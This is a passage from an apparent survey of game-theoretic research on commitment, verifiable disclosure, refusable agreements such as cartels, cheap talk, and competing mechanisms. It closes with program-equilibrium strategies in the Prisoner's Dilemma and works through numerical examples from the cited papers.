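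The fourth arrangement gives the firms the highest average profit they can get with contracts but without disclosure. For firms to report their values honestly, a firm's profit can rise with its value at a rate no greater than its chance of winning. If P(s) is that chance for a firm with value s, the average profit is at most the integral of (1 − s)P(s) from 0 to 1. P cannot fall as the value rises, so the integral is largest when every value has the same chance, 1/2. Commitment alone therefore raises the average profit from 1/6 to 1/4, and conditional disclosure raises it to almost 1/3. However, a firm with a value below 0.5 would do better with the coin toss than with conditional disclosure.

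### When the informed side needs no commitment

In the war example, the uninformed country has to bind itself before the informed one will disclose anything. Sometimes the informed side could also gain by committing in advance to a rule about what it will disclose. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, ask when it can do equally well without that commitment. In their model, a sender learns the facts and can make any true statement about them, however vague. A receiver then chooses from a finite list of actions, and the sender cares only about which one the receiver chooses.

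Titova and Zhang prove that the sender does as well without commitment as with it if and only if at least one of its best outcomes under commitment has two properties. The outcome must assign a single action to each state of the facts, without randomisation. It must also give the sender at least as much in every state as revealing that state would, because otherwise the sender would reveal it.

In one example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. A prosecutor who could commit to a rule in advance would recommend conviction for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge would follow the recommendation because half of the defendants recommended for conviction would be guilty, and the prosecutor would win 60 percent of cases. Without commitment, the prosecutor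 would want to recommend conviction for every innocent defendant too, so the judge would stop following the recommendation. The prosecutor could then win only by proving guilt, which would be possible in 30 percent of cases.

Richer evidence can replace commitment. Suppose that all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones were near the scene of the crime, and that the prosecutor can prove who was there. When the prosecutor shows that a defendant was near the scene, the judge convicts because half of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor cannot show this for the other innocent defendants. The prosecutor therefore wins 60 percent of cases without commitment or randomisation. Titova and Zhang show that the sender can always achieve the commitment outcome this way when the receiver has two actions and the facts vary continuously. With three or more actions, the sender may still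 prefer to reveal some states, and the commitment outcome would then unravel.

The prosecutor's evidence is fixed in this model. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and disclose only the results it likes. The sender can no longer get its full-commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender could benefit from choosing among the results.

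Conditional devices are still needed in the war example despite these results. In Titova and Zhang's model, the value the sender places on each of the receiver's actions does not depend on the facts, but the harm an attack does to country 2 depends on where its weak point is. Country 2 would also gain nothing by committing to a disclosure rule of its own if country 1 remained free to attack what the inspectors found.

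## Agreements that can be refused

In the agreements described so far, a player who stays out faces a punishment that the others have bound themselves to carry out. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, instead consider agreements that need everyone's consent, such as cartels and treaties. If one firm refuses to join a cartel, there is no cartel, and each firm does what is best for itself in the default game. The refuser therefore faces only what the others would choose to do anyway. Those choices depend on the others' beliefs, which may change when they see who accepted and who refused.

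### How answers change the value of refusing

Celik and Peters consider two firms that make the same product. If we multiply the paper's prices and costs by 80 to get rounder numbers, the price is 80 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Firm 1's cost is 56 per unit, and everyone knows this. Firm 2's cost is equally likely to be 52 or 80 per unit, and only firm 2 knows which. Without a cartel, the firms choose their outputs simultaneously.

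If firm 2's cost is 80, it produces nothing, because the price can never exceed 80. Let b be the probability that firm 1 gives to a cost of 52. The best replies of firm 1 and of a low-cost firm 2 are

q₁ = (24 − b q₂)/2 and q₂ = (28 − q₁)/2,

which together give

q₁ = (48 − 28b)/(4 − b) and q₂ = 32/(4 − b).

Each firm's expected profit is the square of its output.

A low-cost firm 2 wants firm 1 to know that its cost is low, because firm 1 then produces less. Firm 2 earns 83.6 if b is 1/2, but only 64 if firm 1 is sure that firm 2's cost is 80. So if firm 1 would take a refusal as a sign of high cost, a low-cost firm 2 will accept worse terms than it otherwise would.

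Firm 1 has no private information, so its refusal reveals nothing. But firm 2's answer can change what firm 1 gets by refusing. Suppose firm 2 accepts the cartel if its cost is 52 and refuses if its cost is 80. The firms answer simultaneously and then see each other's answers. If firm 1 refuses, it will learn firm 2's cost from firm 2's answer before choosing its output, and firm 2 will know that firm 1 has learned it.

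If firm 1 learned firm 2's cost secretly, its average profit would rise from 94.4 to 99.6. But when the information is public, a low-cost firm 2 expects firm 1 to cut its output, and raises its own from 9.1 to 10.7. Firm 1 then earns 44.4 against a low-cost rival and 144 against a high-cost one. The average is 94.2, slightly less than the 94.4 it would earn without learning the cost.

### A cartel that one type rejects

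Celik and Peters use this drop to support an agreement that would otherwise be impossible. Under the proposed contract, firm 1 produces nothing, and firm 2 produces 14 units and pays 44.4 to firm 1. A low-cost firm 2 earns a monopoly profit of 196 and keeps 151.6 of it, so it accepts. A high-cost firm 2 would lose money on every unit, so it refuses and produces nothing, which leaves firm 1 with a monopoly profit of 144. Firm 1 is willing to accept because, whether it accepts or refuses, it gets 44.4 when firm 2 has low costs and 144 when firm 2 has high costs.

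The cheaper firm always supplies the whole market, which maximises the firms' joint profit, and firm 1 expects a profit of 94.2. If a contract specified the same outputs and payments but both types of firm 2 accepted it, firm 2's acceptance would reveal nothing about its type, and firm 1 could expect 94.4 by refusing. Any agreement that every type accepts must therefore give firm 1 at least 94.4. The revelation principle doesn't cover this case, because the decision whether to take part conveys information about firm 2's type.

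There is a limit to how far such information can lower a player's payoff. Let V(b) be firm 1's payoff in the default game when it holds belief b. Firm 2's answer replaces the initial belief b₀ with one of several new beliefs bₖ, with probabilities pₖ, and these must average out to b₀. The lowest payoff that firm 1 can expect from refusing is therefore

min Σ pₖV(bₖ), subject to Σ pₖbₖ = b₀.

In the example, the minimum is 94. It occurs when firm 2 always accepts if its cost is low and accepts with probability 1/4 if its cost is high. An acceptance then raises the probability of low cost to 0.8, and a refusal shows that the cost is high. Acceptance has probability 5/8, so firm 1 expects 5/8 × 64 + 3/8 × 144 = 94.

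Celik and Peters prove a similar lower bound for any number of players with independent types. They also show that rejections are unnecessary if revealing information cannot push any player's payoff below its value under the initial beliefs. In the example, this condition holds if the initial probability of low cost is at least 0.8. The effect in the example is less than half a percent of firm 1's profit.

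### Offers that reveal part of a type

In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters let players reveal information without anyone having to reject the agreement. Each player's contract contains a statement about that player's type and a list that assigns an agreement to every combination of statements. A statement is a set of probabilities, such as "my cost is low with probability 0.8". If the players' lists match, the agreement for their statements takes effect, and the players then report their exact types. If the lists don't match, the contracts are void and the players play the default game, with beliefs updated to reflect the statements.

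A low-cost firm 2 can always state 0.8, while a high-cost firm 2 states 0.8 one time in four and 0 otherwise. These statements are accurate on average and give firm 1 the same information as the acceptances and refusals did, so both types of firm 2 can now sign.

A player has to decide whether to offer the matching list before it sees the others' statements. For no type to refuse, its payoff from the agreement must satisfy

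xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ E[Vᵢ(tᵢ, bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)],

where bᵢ is what the others believe about player i if it refuses, and b₋ᵢ is what the statements lead everyone to believe about the others. The average is over the statements that player i might read. A mechanism designer who cannot punish, and who offers only contracts that every type accepts, faces the same condition with b₋ᵢ fixed at the common prior.

Celik and Peters illustrate the difference with a version of the cartel in which firm 1's cost is also private and is equally likely to be 48 or 56. They assume that firm 2 would take a refusal as proof that firm 1's cost is 56. Their equilibrium concept allows this belief but does not require it. Their formulas also give the values when firm 2 infers nothing from a refusal:

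| Value of refusing to firm 1 | Cost 48 | Cost 56 |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal taken as proof of cost 56, no statement by firm 2** | 188.1 | 94.4 |
| **Refusal taken as proof of cost 56, firm 2 makes its statement** | 186 | 94 |
| **Nothing inferred from refusal, no statement by firm 2** | 196 | 100 |
| **Nothing inferred from refusal, firm 2 makes its statement** | 193.7 | 99.2 |

Firm 2's statement makes refusing less attractive in both cases, so the result does not depend on a harsh belief about the firm that refuses.

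Revealing information early makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose that the cheaper firm supplies the whole market and that payments between the firms give an honest firm 1 exactly 186 if its cost is 48 and 94 if its cost is 56. Before firm 2 makes a statement, a firm 1 with cost 48 would expect only 142 from claiming a cost of 56. But if firm 2 states that its cost is certainly 80, the same lie would earn firm 1 190, which is more than the 186 from honesty.

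The firms can solve this by making the payments depend on firm 2's statement. When firm 2 states 0, firm 1 receives an extra 10.8 if it reports 48 and pays an extra 10.8 if it reports 56. When firm 2 states 0.8, firm 1 pays an extra 6.48 if it reports 48 and receives an extra 6.48 if it reports 56. These adjustments average out to zero because 3/8 × 10.8 equals 5/8 × 6.48, so they don't affect either firm's decision to join. When firm 2 states 0, firm 1 now gets 196.8 from reporting honestly and 179.2 from lying.

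In general, the players must have a reason to make accurate statements and then to report honestly whatever the statements reveal. Celik and Peters prove that an outcome is an equilibrium if and only if it meets these requirements and the condition on refusals. Every outcome that the designer without punishments could achieve through unanimous acceptance qualifies, since the players can make uninformative statements. Some outcomes that this designer could not achieve also qualify.

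### Two different designers

Peters and Szentes find that players whose contracts reveal information can generally achieve less than a mechanism designer, while Celik and Peters find that they can achieve more. The findings are consistent because only the designer in Peters and Szentes can enforce punishments.

In the first version of the cartel, a designer with enforceable punishments could order firm 2 to produce 24 units if firm 1 refused. The price would then be at most 56, and firm 1 could not make a profit. Firm 2 would not choose to do this. If firm 1 stayed out of the market, a low-cost firm 2 would rather produce 14 units, and a high-cost firm 2 would lose 24 on each unit it made.

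| What happens if firm 1 refuses | Firm 1's expected profit |
|---|---|
| **Firm 2 must flood the market** | 0 |
| **Default game, after firm 2 partly reveals its cost** | 94 |
| **Default game, after firm 2 fully reveals its cost** | 94.2 |
| **Default game, with nothing revealed** | 94.4 |

If the punishment is fixed in advance, revealing information can only help the refuser choose its best reply. But when the other players are free to respond, they also adjust to what the refuser now knows, which can hurt the refuser more than the information helps. Revealing information can therefore weaken an enforced punishment but strengthen the mild threat of playing the default game.

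The right designer to compare against depends on what the players can bind themselves to do. A program that acts for its owner can carry out a punishment as easily as an agreement. Firms or governments may be able to sign a joint agreement but have no way to bind themselves to a response that lowers their own payoffs if others don't sign. Celik and Peters note that their model allows far fewer outcomes than players could support with enforceable punishments.

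### What to believe after a veto

If every type is supposed to accept an agreement, a refusal is unexpected, and the common prior does not determine what the other players should conclude from it. Forges and Serrano observe that theories of how groups reach agreements usually assume that nobody learns anything from a failed attempt, and they call for alternatives. Cramton and Palfrey had already proposed one in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1990, published in 1995), for players who vote on an agreement and play the default game if anyone vetoes it.

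A group of types is a credible veto set if, when the other players believe the vetoer belongs to it, no type in the group loses by vetoing and no type outside it gains. An agreement is ratifiable if no such group exists, or if there is one whose members are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting.

In their main example, two firms have costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the price is 1 minus total output. They consider a cartel in which the firm with the lower cost produces the monopoly output and the firms share the revenue in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. If a veto taught nobody anything, every type would accept. But firms with costs below about 0.444 form a credible veto set:

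| A firm's cost | Profit in the cartel | Profit after a veto, if the rival infers nothing | Profit after a veto, if the rival infers a cost below 0.444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| **0.22** | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| **0.7** | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

A rival that expects a low-cost competitor produces less, so low-cost firms profit from vetoing the cartel if the rival takes a veto as a sign of low costs. High-cost firms gain enough from the cartel to prefer it even then, so the rival's inference is correct. Cramton and Palfrey conclude that the cartel is not ratifiable, although it is efficient for the firms and passes the usual test.

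Learning from a veto can also help an agreement. Cramton and Palfrey consider a rule that any firm that produces must produce at least a small minimum quantity. A firm with a cost just below 0.83 would earn a small profit without the rule but nothing with it, so it would veto the rule if its rival learned nothing from the veto. But if the rival takes the veto as a sign of the highest possible cost, the rival produces more, and a firm with a cost above 0.75 also earns nothing after a veto. No type then gains from vetoing the rule.

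Cramton and Palfrey restrict what players may believe after a surprise, which can rule out some agreements, whereas Celik and Peters allow any belief. This difference doesn't affect the cartel that high-cost firms reject, because firm 2 is expected to accept in some cases and refuse in others. The common prior therefore determines what firm 1 should conclude from either answer.

### Consent after talking

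Players might also talk first and decide afterwards whether to sign. Suppose that a well-digger knows whether there is water under a farmer's north field or south field, which are equally likely. A well is worth 100 to the farmer in the north field and 20 in the south field, and digging costs 10 in either. The fee cannot depend on whether the digger finds water. If the farmer agrees in advance to pay 50 for a well wherever the digger recommends, and the digger is honest, the farmer expects

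0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 50 = 10,

and signs. But if the farmer can wait for the recommendation and it is "south", the deal is worth 20 − 50 = −30, and the farmer refuses. A lower fee for the south field would not help, because the digger would then always recommend the north. With an honest digger, the fee can be as high as 60 if the farmer has to sign first, but no higher than 20 if the farmer can refuse after hearing the recommendation.

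*Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* (Forges, Horst and Salomon, 2014) studies agreements of this kind between an informed and an uninformed player. The informed player sends a message, and both players must then approve an agreement that depends on it. The message is cheap talk, which means that it has no direct effect on payoffs and the uninformed player cannot verify it. The agreement must be posterior individually rational, which means that neither player would rather refuse it once the message has been sent.

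Sometimes no such agreement exists. Forges and Horst (2017), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Cooperation*, give an example, in which the informed player's payoff comes first:

| Informed player's type | Informed player's action | Uninformed player chooses L | Uninformed player chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | T | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **1** | B | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | T | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **2** | B | 4, 0 | 1, 4 |

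If both types sometimes send the same message, the agreement that follows must prescribe the same actions for both. For any pair of actions, the two types' payoffs sum to at most 4. But if they refuse, type 1 can play T and type 2 can play B, and their payoffs sum to 5 whatever the uninformed player does. At least one type therefore refuses.

If the message reveals the type, the uninformed player can get 4 by playing L against type 1 and R against type 2, and won't accept less. Each type then gets at most 1. To stop type 1 from refusing after its own message, the uninformed player must respond to a refusal with L. But then type 2 can send type 1's message, refuse the agreement, play B and get 4.

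The players would not have this problem if they had to sign before talking. If the types are equally likely, the players could agree that type 1 plays T, type 2 plays B, and a coin toss decides between L and R. Each type would expect a payoff of 2.5 and the uninformed player would expect 2, and nobody could do better by refusing. Once the uninformed player has heard the type, however, an expected payoff of 2 is no longer enough to keep that player from refusing.

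The game has no uniform punishment, because L hurts type 1 most and R hurts type 2 most. Forges and colleagues prove that an agreement always exists if the uninformed player has a uniform punishment. Their proof uses results about infinitely repeated games in which one player has private information.

In their result, players can also punish a refusal with actions they would not choose freely. Forges and Horst show why this matters by changing the uninformed player's payoffs in the example to 4 for T with L or B with R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the informed player reveals its type and the players consider the coin-toss agreement, which is worth 2 to the uninformed player. If the informed player can threaten to choose between T and B at random, refusing is also worth 2, and the uninformed player accepts. Without that threat, type 1 would play T after a refusal, so the uninformed player would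 refuse, play L and get 4. Forges and Horst show that no other agreement would work either.

When an agreement does exist, the best message may be only partly informative. In another of Forges and Horst's examples, the informed player has two equally likely types and sends one of two messages, each of which is right four times in five. The resulting agreements raise each type's payoff from 0 to 6⅔ and the uninformed player's from 7 to 8. A fully informative message would fail because at least one type would gain by claiming to be the other. Without any message, the uninformed player would insist on an action that leaves at least one type worse off than refusing.

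Forges and Horst's 2017 draft states that a uniform punishment is enough even without enforcement, if the informed player's action doesn't affect the uninformed player and the uninformed player would be willing to carry out the punishment under some belief. Forges and Renault (2021), in *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval*, report that the published version proves existence only when the informed player agrees to cooperate before talking. The case in which consent comes last therefore needed a different approach.

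Forges and Renault simplify the problem by giving each type of the informed player a fixed payoff from refusing, so that beliefs no longer affect this payoff. They assume that a refusal is very bad for the uninformed player, as when a government negotiates with kidnappers, and that each type would accept some offer.

With two types, the players can always avoid a refusal. If some offer is acceptable to both types, the uninformed player can make the best such offer without learning anything. Otherwise, each type would refuse any offer the other accepts, so neither gains by pretending to be the other and both can reveal themselves. With three types this argument fails, because each pair of types may have an offer that both accept even though no offer is acceptable to all three. Forges and Renault give a three-type game in which every equilibrium has some risk of refusal, even if the informed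 player chooses its messages at random. In their example, a mediator who controls what the uninformed player learns can remove that risk.

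## What a deviator learns before acting

The devices in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* support everything that a mechanism designer could achieve, while the public contracts of Peters and Szentes generally support less. The gap depends on whether a deviator knows the other players' types when it acts. Enforcement doesn't explain it, because both models let players bind themselves to punish a deviator. Peters and Szentes give a small game in which that knowledge determines whether an agreement can hold.

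### One game under different rules

The row player has two equally likely types, and the column player has no private information. The payoffs are those of the first two types in the three-type game, with the row player's first:

| Type 1 | Column plays b₁ | Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |

| Type 2 | Column plays b₁ | Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
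| **a₁** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **a₂** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to use a₁ and b₁ when the row player is type 1, and a₂ and b₂ when it is type 2. This target gives each of them 3. It is incentive compatible because a row player that misreported its type would get 2.

The row player has no reason to refuse the target either. If the column player responds to a refusal by choosing each of its actions half the time, type 1 expects (3 − 1)/2 = 1 from a₁ and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 from a₂. Type 2 also expects 1 from either action.

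The column player's choice depends on what it knows. Suppose it deviates after learning that it faces type 1, and that type 1 punishes it by playing a₁ with probability p. The column player then expects 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p from b₁ and 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 from b₂. It picks the better of the two and gets

max[4 − p, 5p − 1].

The first figure falls as p rises and the second grows, so their maximum is smallest at p = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. The calculation for type 2 is the same with the actions swapped. A deviator that knows the type can therefore always get more than the target payoff of 3.

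Now suppose that the column player has to act without knowing the row player's type. Type 1 of the row player can punish a deviation by playing a₂, and type 2 by playing a₁. The column player then expects (4 − 1)/2 = 3/2 from b₁ and (−1 + 4)/2 = 3/2 from b₂. No punishment is harsher, because the column player can expect at least 3/2 against each type by tossing a coin between its actions. Deviating would now lose the column player half its payoff, so the target is also interim individually rational.

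Public contracts cannot support the target because, as in the three-type game, they would reveal the type to a deviator who has left their own actions open. The two-player devices can support it because a deviator's device cannot read the row player's type report or fall-back action (a₂ for type 1 and a₁ for type 2).

The same test separates the other arrangements for commitment:

| Arrangement | What a deviating column player knows about the type when it acts | Lowest payoff it can expect | Can the target hold? |
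|---|---|---|---|
| **Devices that keep type reports confidential** | only the prior | 3/2 | yes |
| **Proof of type, shown only to players who have committed** | only the prior | 3/2 | yes |
| **Public contracts, with types reported privately afterwards** | only the prior | 3/2 | yes |
| **Public contracts that differ by type** | the type | 19/6 | no |
| **Consent after hearing the type** | the type | 19/6 | no |

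Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, studies the last arrangement.

The row player doesn't need an enforceable punishment here. The default game has many equilibria, although Peters and Szentes describe it as having only one, in which both players choose each action half the time and the column player expects 5/2. In every equilibrium the column player randomises equally, but the row player's types can play a₁ with any probabilities that add up to 1. The punishment that holds the column player to 3/2 is part of one such equilibrium, so the row player would be willing to carry it out without any commitment. In another equilibrium the column player expects 7/2, and a column player who expected that equilibrium to follow a refusal would refuse the target. Under the rules of Celik and Peters, where refusals lead back to the default game, the players can therefore reach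 the target if they expect a refusal to lead to an equilibrium worth at most 3 to the column player and the row player makes no revealing statement beforehand.

### What publicity costs, and who pays

With its extra knowledge, the column player can get 19/6 by deviating, instead of 3/2. This is only 1/6 more than its target payoff, but the row player loses much more than that. If players don't randomise over which contract to offer, the row player's expected payoff is exactly 1 in every equilibrium with public contracts, the same as in the default game.

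If the two types offer different contracts, the column player's average payoff must be at least 19/6. Both players must then be free to choose once the type is known, because any other arrangement that gives the column player this much leaves the row player with less than the 1 it can always secure. Under free choice, the row player expects 1. If the types offer the same contract, the column player cannot respond to the type, and the only outcomes both sides would accept are equilibria of the default game, where the row player also expects 1.

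Players who do randomise over contracts can recover most of this loss. Suppose that each contract also contains a number from 1 to 6, chosen at random, and that the players add the two numbers and divide by 6. For five of the six possible remainders they follow the target. For the sixth, they choose the actions that give the row player 0 and the column player 4, which are a₂ and b₁ for type 1 and a₁ and b₂ for type 2. The column player then expects

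5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 4 = 19/6,

so it no longer gains by deviating. The row player expects 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, and would expect only 1.5 by offering the other type's contract. Publicity still costs the row player something, because it has to pay the column player for knowledge that it would rather have kept secret.

### How much a deviator can know

An agreement can survive some leakage. Suppose that the players use confidential devices, but a deviating column player receives a tip about the row player's type that is right with probability r. The row player doesn't know what the tip was. If the row player uses the punishment that works best against an ignorant deviator, the column player follows the tip and gets 4 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. It expects

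4r − (1 − r) = 5r − 1.

The row player cannot improve on this punishment as long as r is at most 5/6. The target therefore holds if the tip is right no more than four times in five. If the tip is right nine times in ten, the column player would deviate.

Information that both players share undermines the target less than a secret tip does. If there is no tip and the common prior gives type 1 a probability π of at least 1/2, the row player can adjust its punishment to the prior and hold the column player to a payoff of (20π − 1)/6. This is below 3 whenever π is below 0.95. A column player that is 90 percent sure of the type therefore accepts the target if the row player knows how sure it is, but not if its confidence comes from a secret tip.

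### Open laws and sealed bids

A deviator can exploit information only if it learns it in time to respond. When contracts are public, an early deadline for choosing actions would not be enough to protect an agreement, because a deviator that had to fix its conduct when it signed could still make its action depend on the other players' contracts, by writing "b₁ against this text and b₂ against that one".

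Laws and treaties, such as reciprocal tax agreements, are close to the public case. Peters and Szentes also mention the reciprocal tariff cuts of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A state whose tax law depended on how badly it needed revenue would reveal that need to its neighbours, who could account for it in their own laws. An advertised promise to match a competitor's price is also public, so a rival can read it before setting its own price.

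Sealed tenders are closer to the confidential case. Each bidder's offer may reveal its costs, but the other bidders see it only after they can no longer change their own offers. Auctions with secret reserve prices also keep one side's information from those who might act on it. Such arrangements protect an agreement only if a deviator never sees the hidden information or sees it too late to respond.

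### When the knowledge is worthless

Public contracts can achieve everything a mechanism designer can when players' types are independent and each type affects only its owner's payoff. Economists call this case independent private values, and it includes the standard models of auctions. Peters and Szentes prove the result by replacing a punishment that depends on the punishers' types with its average over those types.

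For example, suppose that in a game of heads and tails the deviator gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 otherwise. The punisher has two equally likely types. Type 1 plays heads and type 2 plays tails. A deviator that doesn't know the type expects 1/2, but one that has read the type in the punisher's contract gets 1. If each type of punisher instead tosses a coin, the deviator expects 1/2 whether or not it knows the type. The coin can replace the type because the type only made the punisher's choice random, and nobody can read the coin in advance.

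In general, let τ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) be the punishment that the designer would use against player i when the others have types t₋ᵢ, and let τ̄₋ᵢ be its average over those types. With independent private values,

E[uᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, τ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] = uᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, τ̄₋ᵢ) for every type tᵢ and action aᵢ.

Player i's payoff does not depend on the others' types because values are private. The average punishment τ̄₋ᵢ is the same for every type of player i because types are independent. If the punishers use τ̄₋ᵢ whatever their types, the deviator has the same best reply after reading any combination of contracts, so it gains nothing by reading them.

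The rest of the agreement does not need to be secret. Each type offers its own contract, which commits it to a single action for each combination of the others' contracts. A player that offers another type's contract therefore cannot choose its action after reading the others' contracts. It gets the payoff it would have got by lying to the designer about its type, which is no higher than its payoff from telling the truth if the target is incentive compatible.

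The two colleagues who need to send someone to a committee meeting could therefore use public contracts, because the value of one colleague's time doesn't affect the other's payoff. The method fails in the game with targets worth 3, because the column player's payoff from a given pair of actions depends on the row player's type. The average punishment in that game is a coin toss between a₁ and a₂, which gives 5/2 to a column player who doesn't know the type but 7/2 to one who does.

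It can also fail if types are correlated. In the example with punishments L and R, suppose the punisher's type usually matches its partner's. If the punisher plays L when it thinks it faces type A and R when it thinks it faces type B, it can hurt both types more than any fixed mixture would.

The proof leaves two practical matters open. When several players punish a deviator, the average may require them to coordinate their random choices, so they need a shared signal that the deviator cannot see. The punishers also choose at random, after the deviation, among the actions their contracts still allow, and the theorem doesn't require this to be in their interest.

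Private values are sufficient but not necessary. The players need a punishment that hurts a deviator just as much after the deviator has read everything. Peters and Szentes note that a trader may be worse off shut out of trading than trading, whatever the trader learns about the others. For example, the buyer of a used car cares about what the seller knows, but a buyer who breaks the agreement gets no car, so knowing its quality doesn't help.

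### Players who hold no secrets

Szentes studies markets in which the players who write the contracts have no private information. Several principals, such as firms, each choose actions and offer contracts to the same agents, such as consumers. The agents know their own types and send private messages to the principals after the contracts are public. Each contract can depend on the other contracts and on the messages.

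A deviating principal learns nothing about types by reading its rivals' contracts, so the trade-off in Peters and Szentes's model doesn't arise. Szentes proves that public contracts can support an outcome if and only if the outcome gives every principal at least its minmax payoff and would also be an equilibrium after some set of contracts that don't refer to one another. This minmax payoff takes into account that everyone acts in their own interest after the contracts are in place.

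The agents' incentive constraints are harder to satisfy with several principals than with a single designer, because an agent can tell different principals different things. In the two-firm example, a consumer could tell each firm that its product is the better one, but would gain nothing, since both firms would then charge 9 and neither product is worth more than 9 to the consumer.

When each agent can deal with only one principal, Szentes finds that the principals can collude and earn what a monopolist would. Szentes therefore recommends banning contracts that depend on other contracts, although such contracts don't always lead to collusion. In support, he cites Hess and Gerstner (1991), which found that prices became more coordinated after the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie promised to match competitors' prices in North Carolina. Most studies of promises to beat a competitor's price, rather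 than match it, do not find that they weaken competition.

### Telling one agent and not the others

In Szentes's model, principals receive private messages but don't send any. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) lets principals tell some agents more than others about how they will decide. A principal that expects the others to punish it can use these disclosures to weaken the punishment, because the others need the agents' help to carry it out.

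In their example, two principals each choose L or H, and the true state is equally likely to be L or H. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, while agent 3 and the principals don't. The payoffs depend on which principals match the state. The first principal's payoff comes first, then the second principal's, then the payoff to each agent:

| | Second principal matches | Second principal doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
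| **First principal matches** | −5, 5, 8 | −5, 5, 1 |
| **First principal doesn't match** | −6, 6, 4.5 | −6, 6, 4.5 |

The first principal can hold the second to 5 only by matching the state every time, and it must learn the state from the agents. Takuro Yamashita showed in 2010 how principals can get this information. Each agent reports its type and recommends a rule for turning the reports into a decision, and the principal follows the rule that all but at most one of them recommend. With three agents, no single agent can change the rule, so each is willing to go along with the others, and the first principal can hold the second to 5.

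Now suppose the second principal chooses L with probability 2/3 and H with probability 1/3, and tells its choice only to agent 1. If agent 1 learns that the second principal hasn't matched the state, it wants the first principal to miss as well, because agent 1 then gets 4.5 instead of 1. The second principal wants this too. If the first principal's decision responded to agent 1's messages, agent 1 would use them to make the first principal miss. To be sure of matching the state, the first principal would have to ignore agent 1.

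Agent 3 doesn't know the state, so the first principal would have to rely on agent 2 alone. But when the state is H, honesty is worth

1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 1 = 3⅓

to agent 2, while claiming that the state is L is worth 4.5. Agent 2 therefore lies, and the first principal misses. Attar and colleagues prove that a disclosure of this kind guarantees the second principal at least 5⅙, whatever mechanism the first principal offers and whichever equilibrium the agents play.

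If both informed agents were told, the first principal could use each one's report to check the other's, so the effect would not be the same. Contracts that can read other contracts don't remove the advantage, because the first principal would still need the agents to tell it the state, even if it learned exactly how the second principal's mechanism works.

Peters and Szentes's deviator gains by learning what the punisher knows, whereas the deviator here gains by changing what the punisher's informants know and want. A lower bound on the payoff that others can force on a player may therefore be too low if it ignores what that player can say in private. Attar and colleagues point to auctioneers who have begun to disclose their reserve prices to only some bidders, and to advertisers who bid without knowing the exact format of the auction.

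Private disclosures can also help principals cooperate. In a second example, two principals want to coordinate their decisions with the agents' types. One principal sends each agent a signal that means nothing on its own but reveals the first principal's decision when combined with the other agents' signals. The agents pass their signals to the second principal, who can then coordinate, and no agent learns enough to want to lie. No mechanism without private disclosures can produce this outcome.

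### Sealing types before anyone deviates

Players can protect a punishment from both kinds of deviator if they fix their type reports before anyone knows whether there will be a deviation. Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, do this with encryption. When players announce their contracts, they all also publish their types in a form that nobody can read without two keys. In a simple version, a player multiplies the number it wants to hide by two secret numbers and publishes the product. Someone who knows only one of the secret numbers cannot work out the hidden number.

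Each player privately sends one key to three other players and the second key to three more. In the next stage, the players tell one another which keys they received. Because three players hold each key, a single liar cannot change the result. The theorem therefore requires at least seven players, one to send the keys and six to receive them.

As with the devices that collect type reports only once, players have no reason to lie while they expect everyone to keep to the agreement. If someone deviates, the punishers can no longer change what they have sealed.

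A deviator could still commit to a rule for using the types as they are decrypted. Peters and Troncoso Valverde prevent this by making a contract's response to messages enforceable only if all but at most one of the other players send its owner the same recommendation. When someone deviates, the others send that player conflicting recommendations. The deviator must then choose an action without learning the others' types, as in the case where the column player could expect a payoff of only 3/2.

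With these rules, players can support every outcome that a mechanism designer could. They can sometimes support more, because their punishments may also depend on what the deviator does. Attar and colleagues note that the outcome in which the second principal gets only 5 is an equilibrium in this model, once there are enough additional agents like agent 3. The informed agents seal their reports before a tip could change what they want to report. In Attar and colleagues' own model, agents release no information until they have seen the principals' mechanisms, so a tip can still change their reports.

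## Programs that disclose and the problem of proving private facts

The theorem on conditional disclosure assumes that players can prove their types. Its devices are abstract and recognise only exact copies of one another, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that checks what the other programs do and discloses and cooperates depending on the result. It extends an earlier program for games with known payoffs.

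### Copying what the other program does

A program can respond to another by running it and copying its action. But if both players submit such a program, the two programs run each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program plays against it and copies that action. Two copies of this program simulate each other until one cooperates unconditionally, which takes about 1/ε calls on average. Every earlier call then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

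In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. At ε = 0.01, the defector averages 1.03, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

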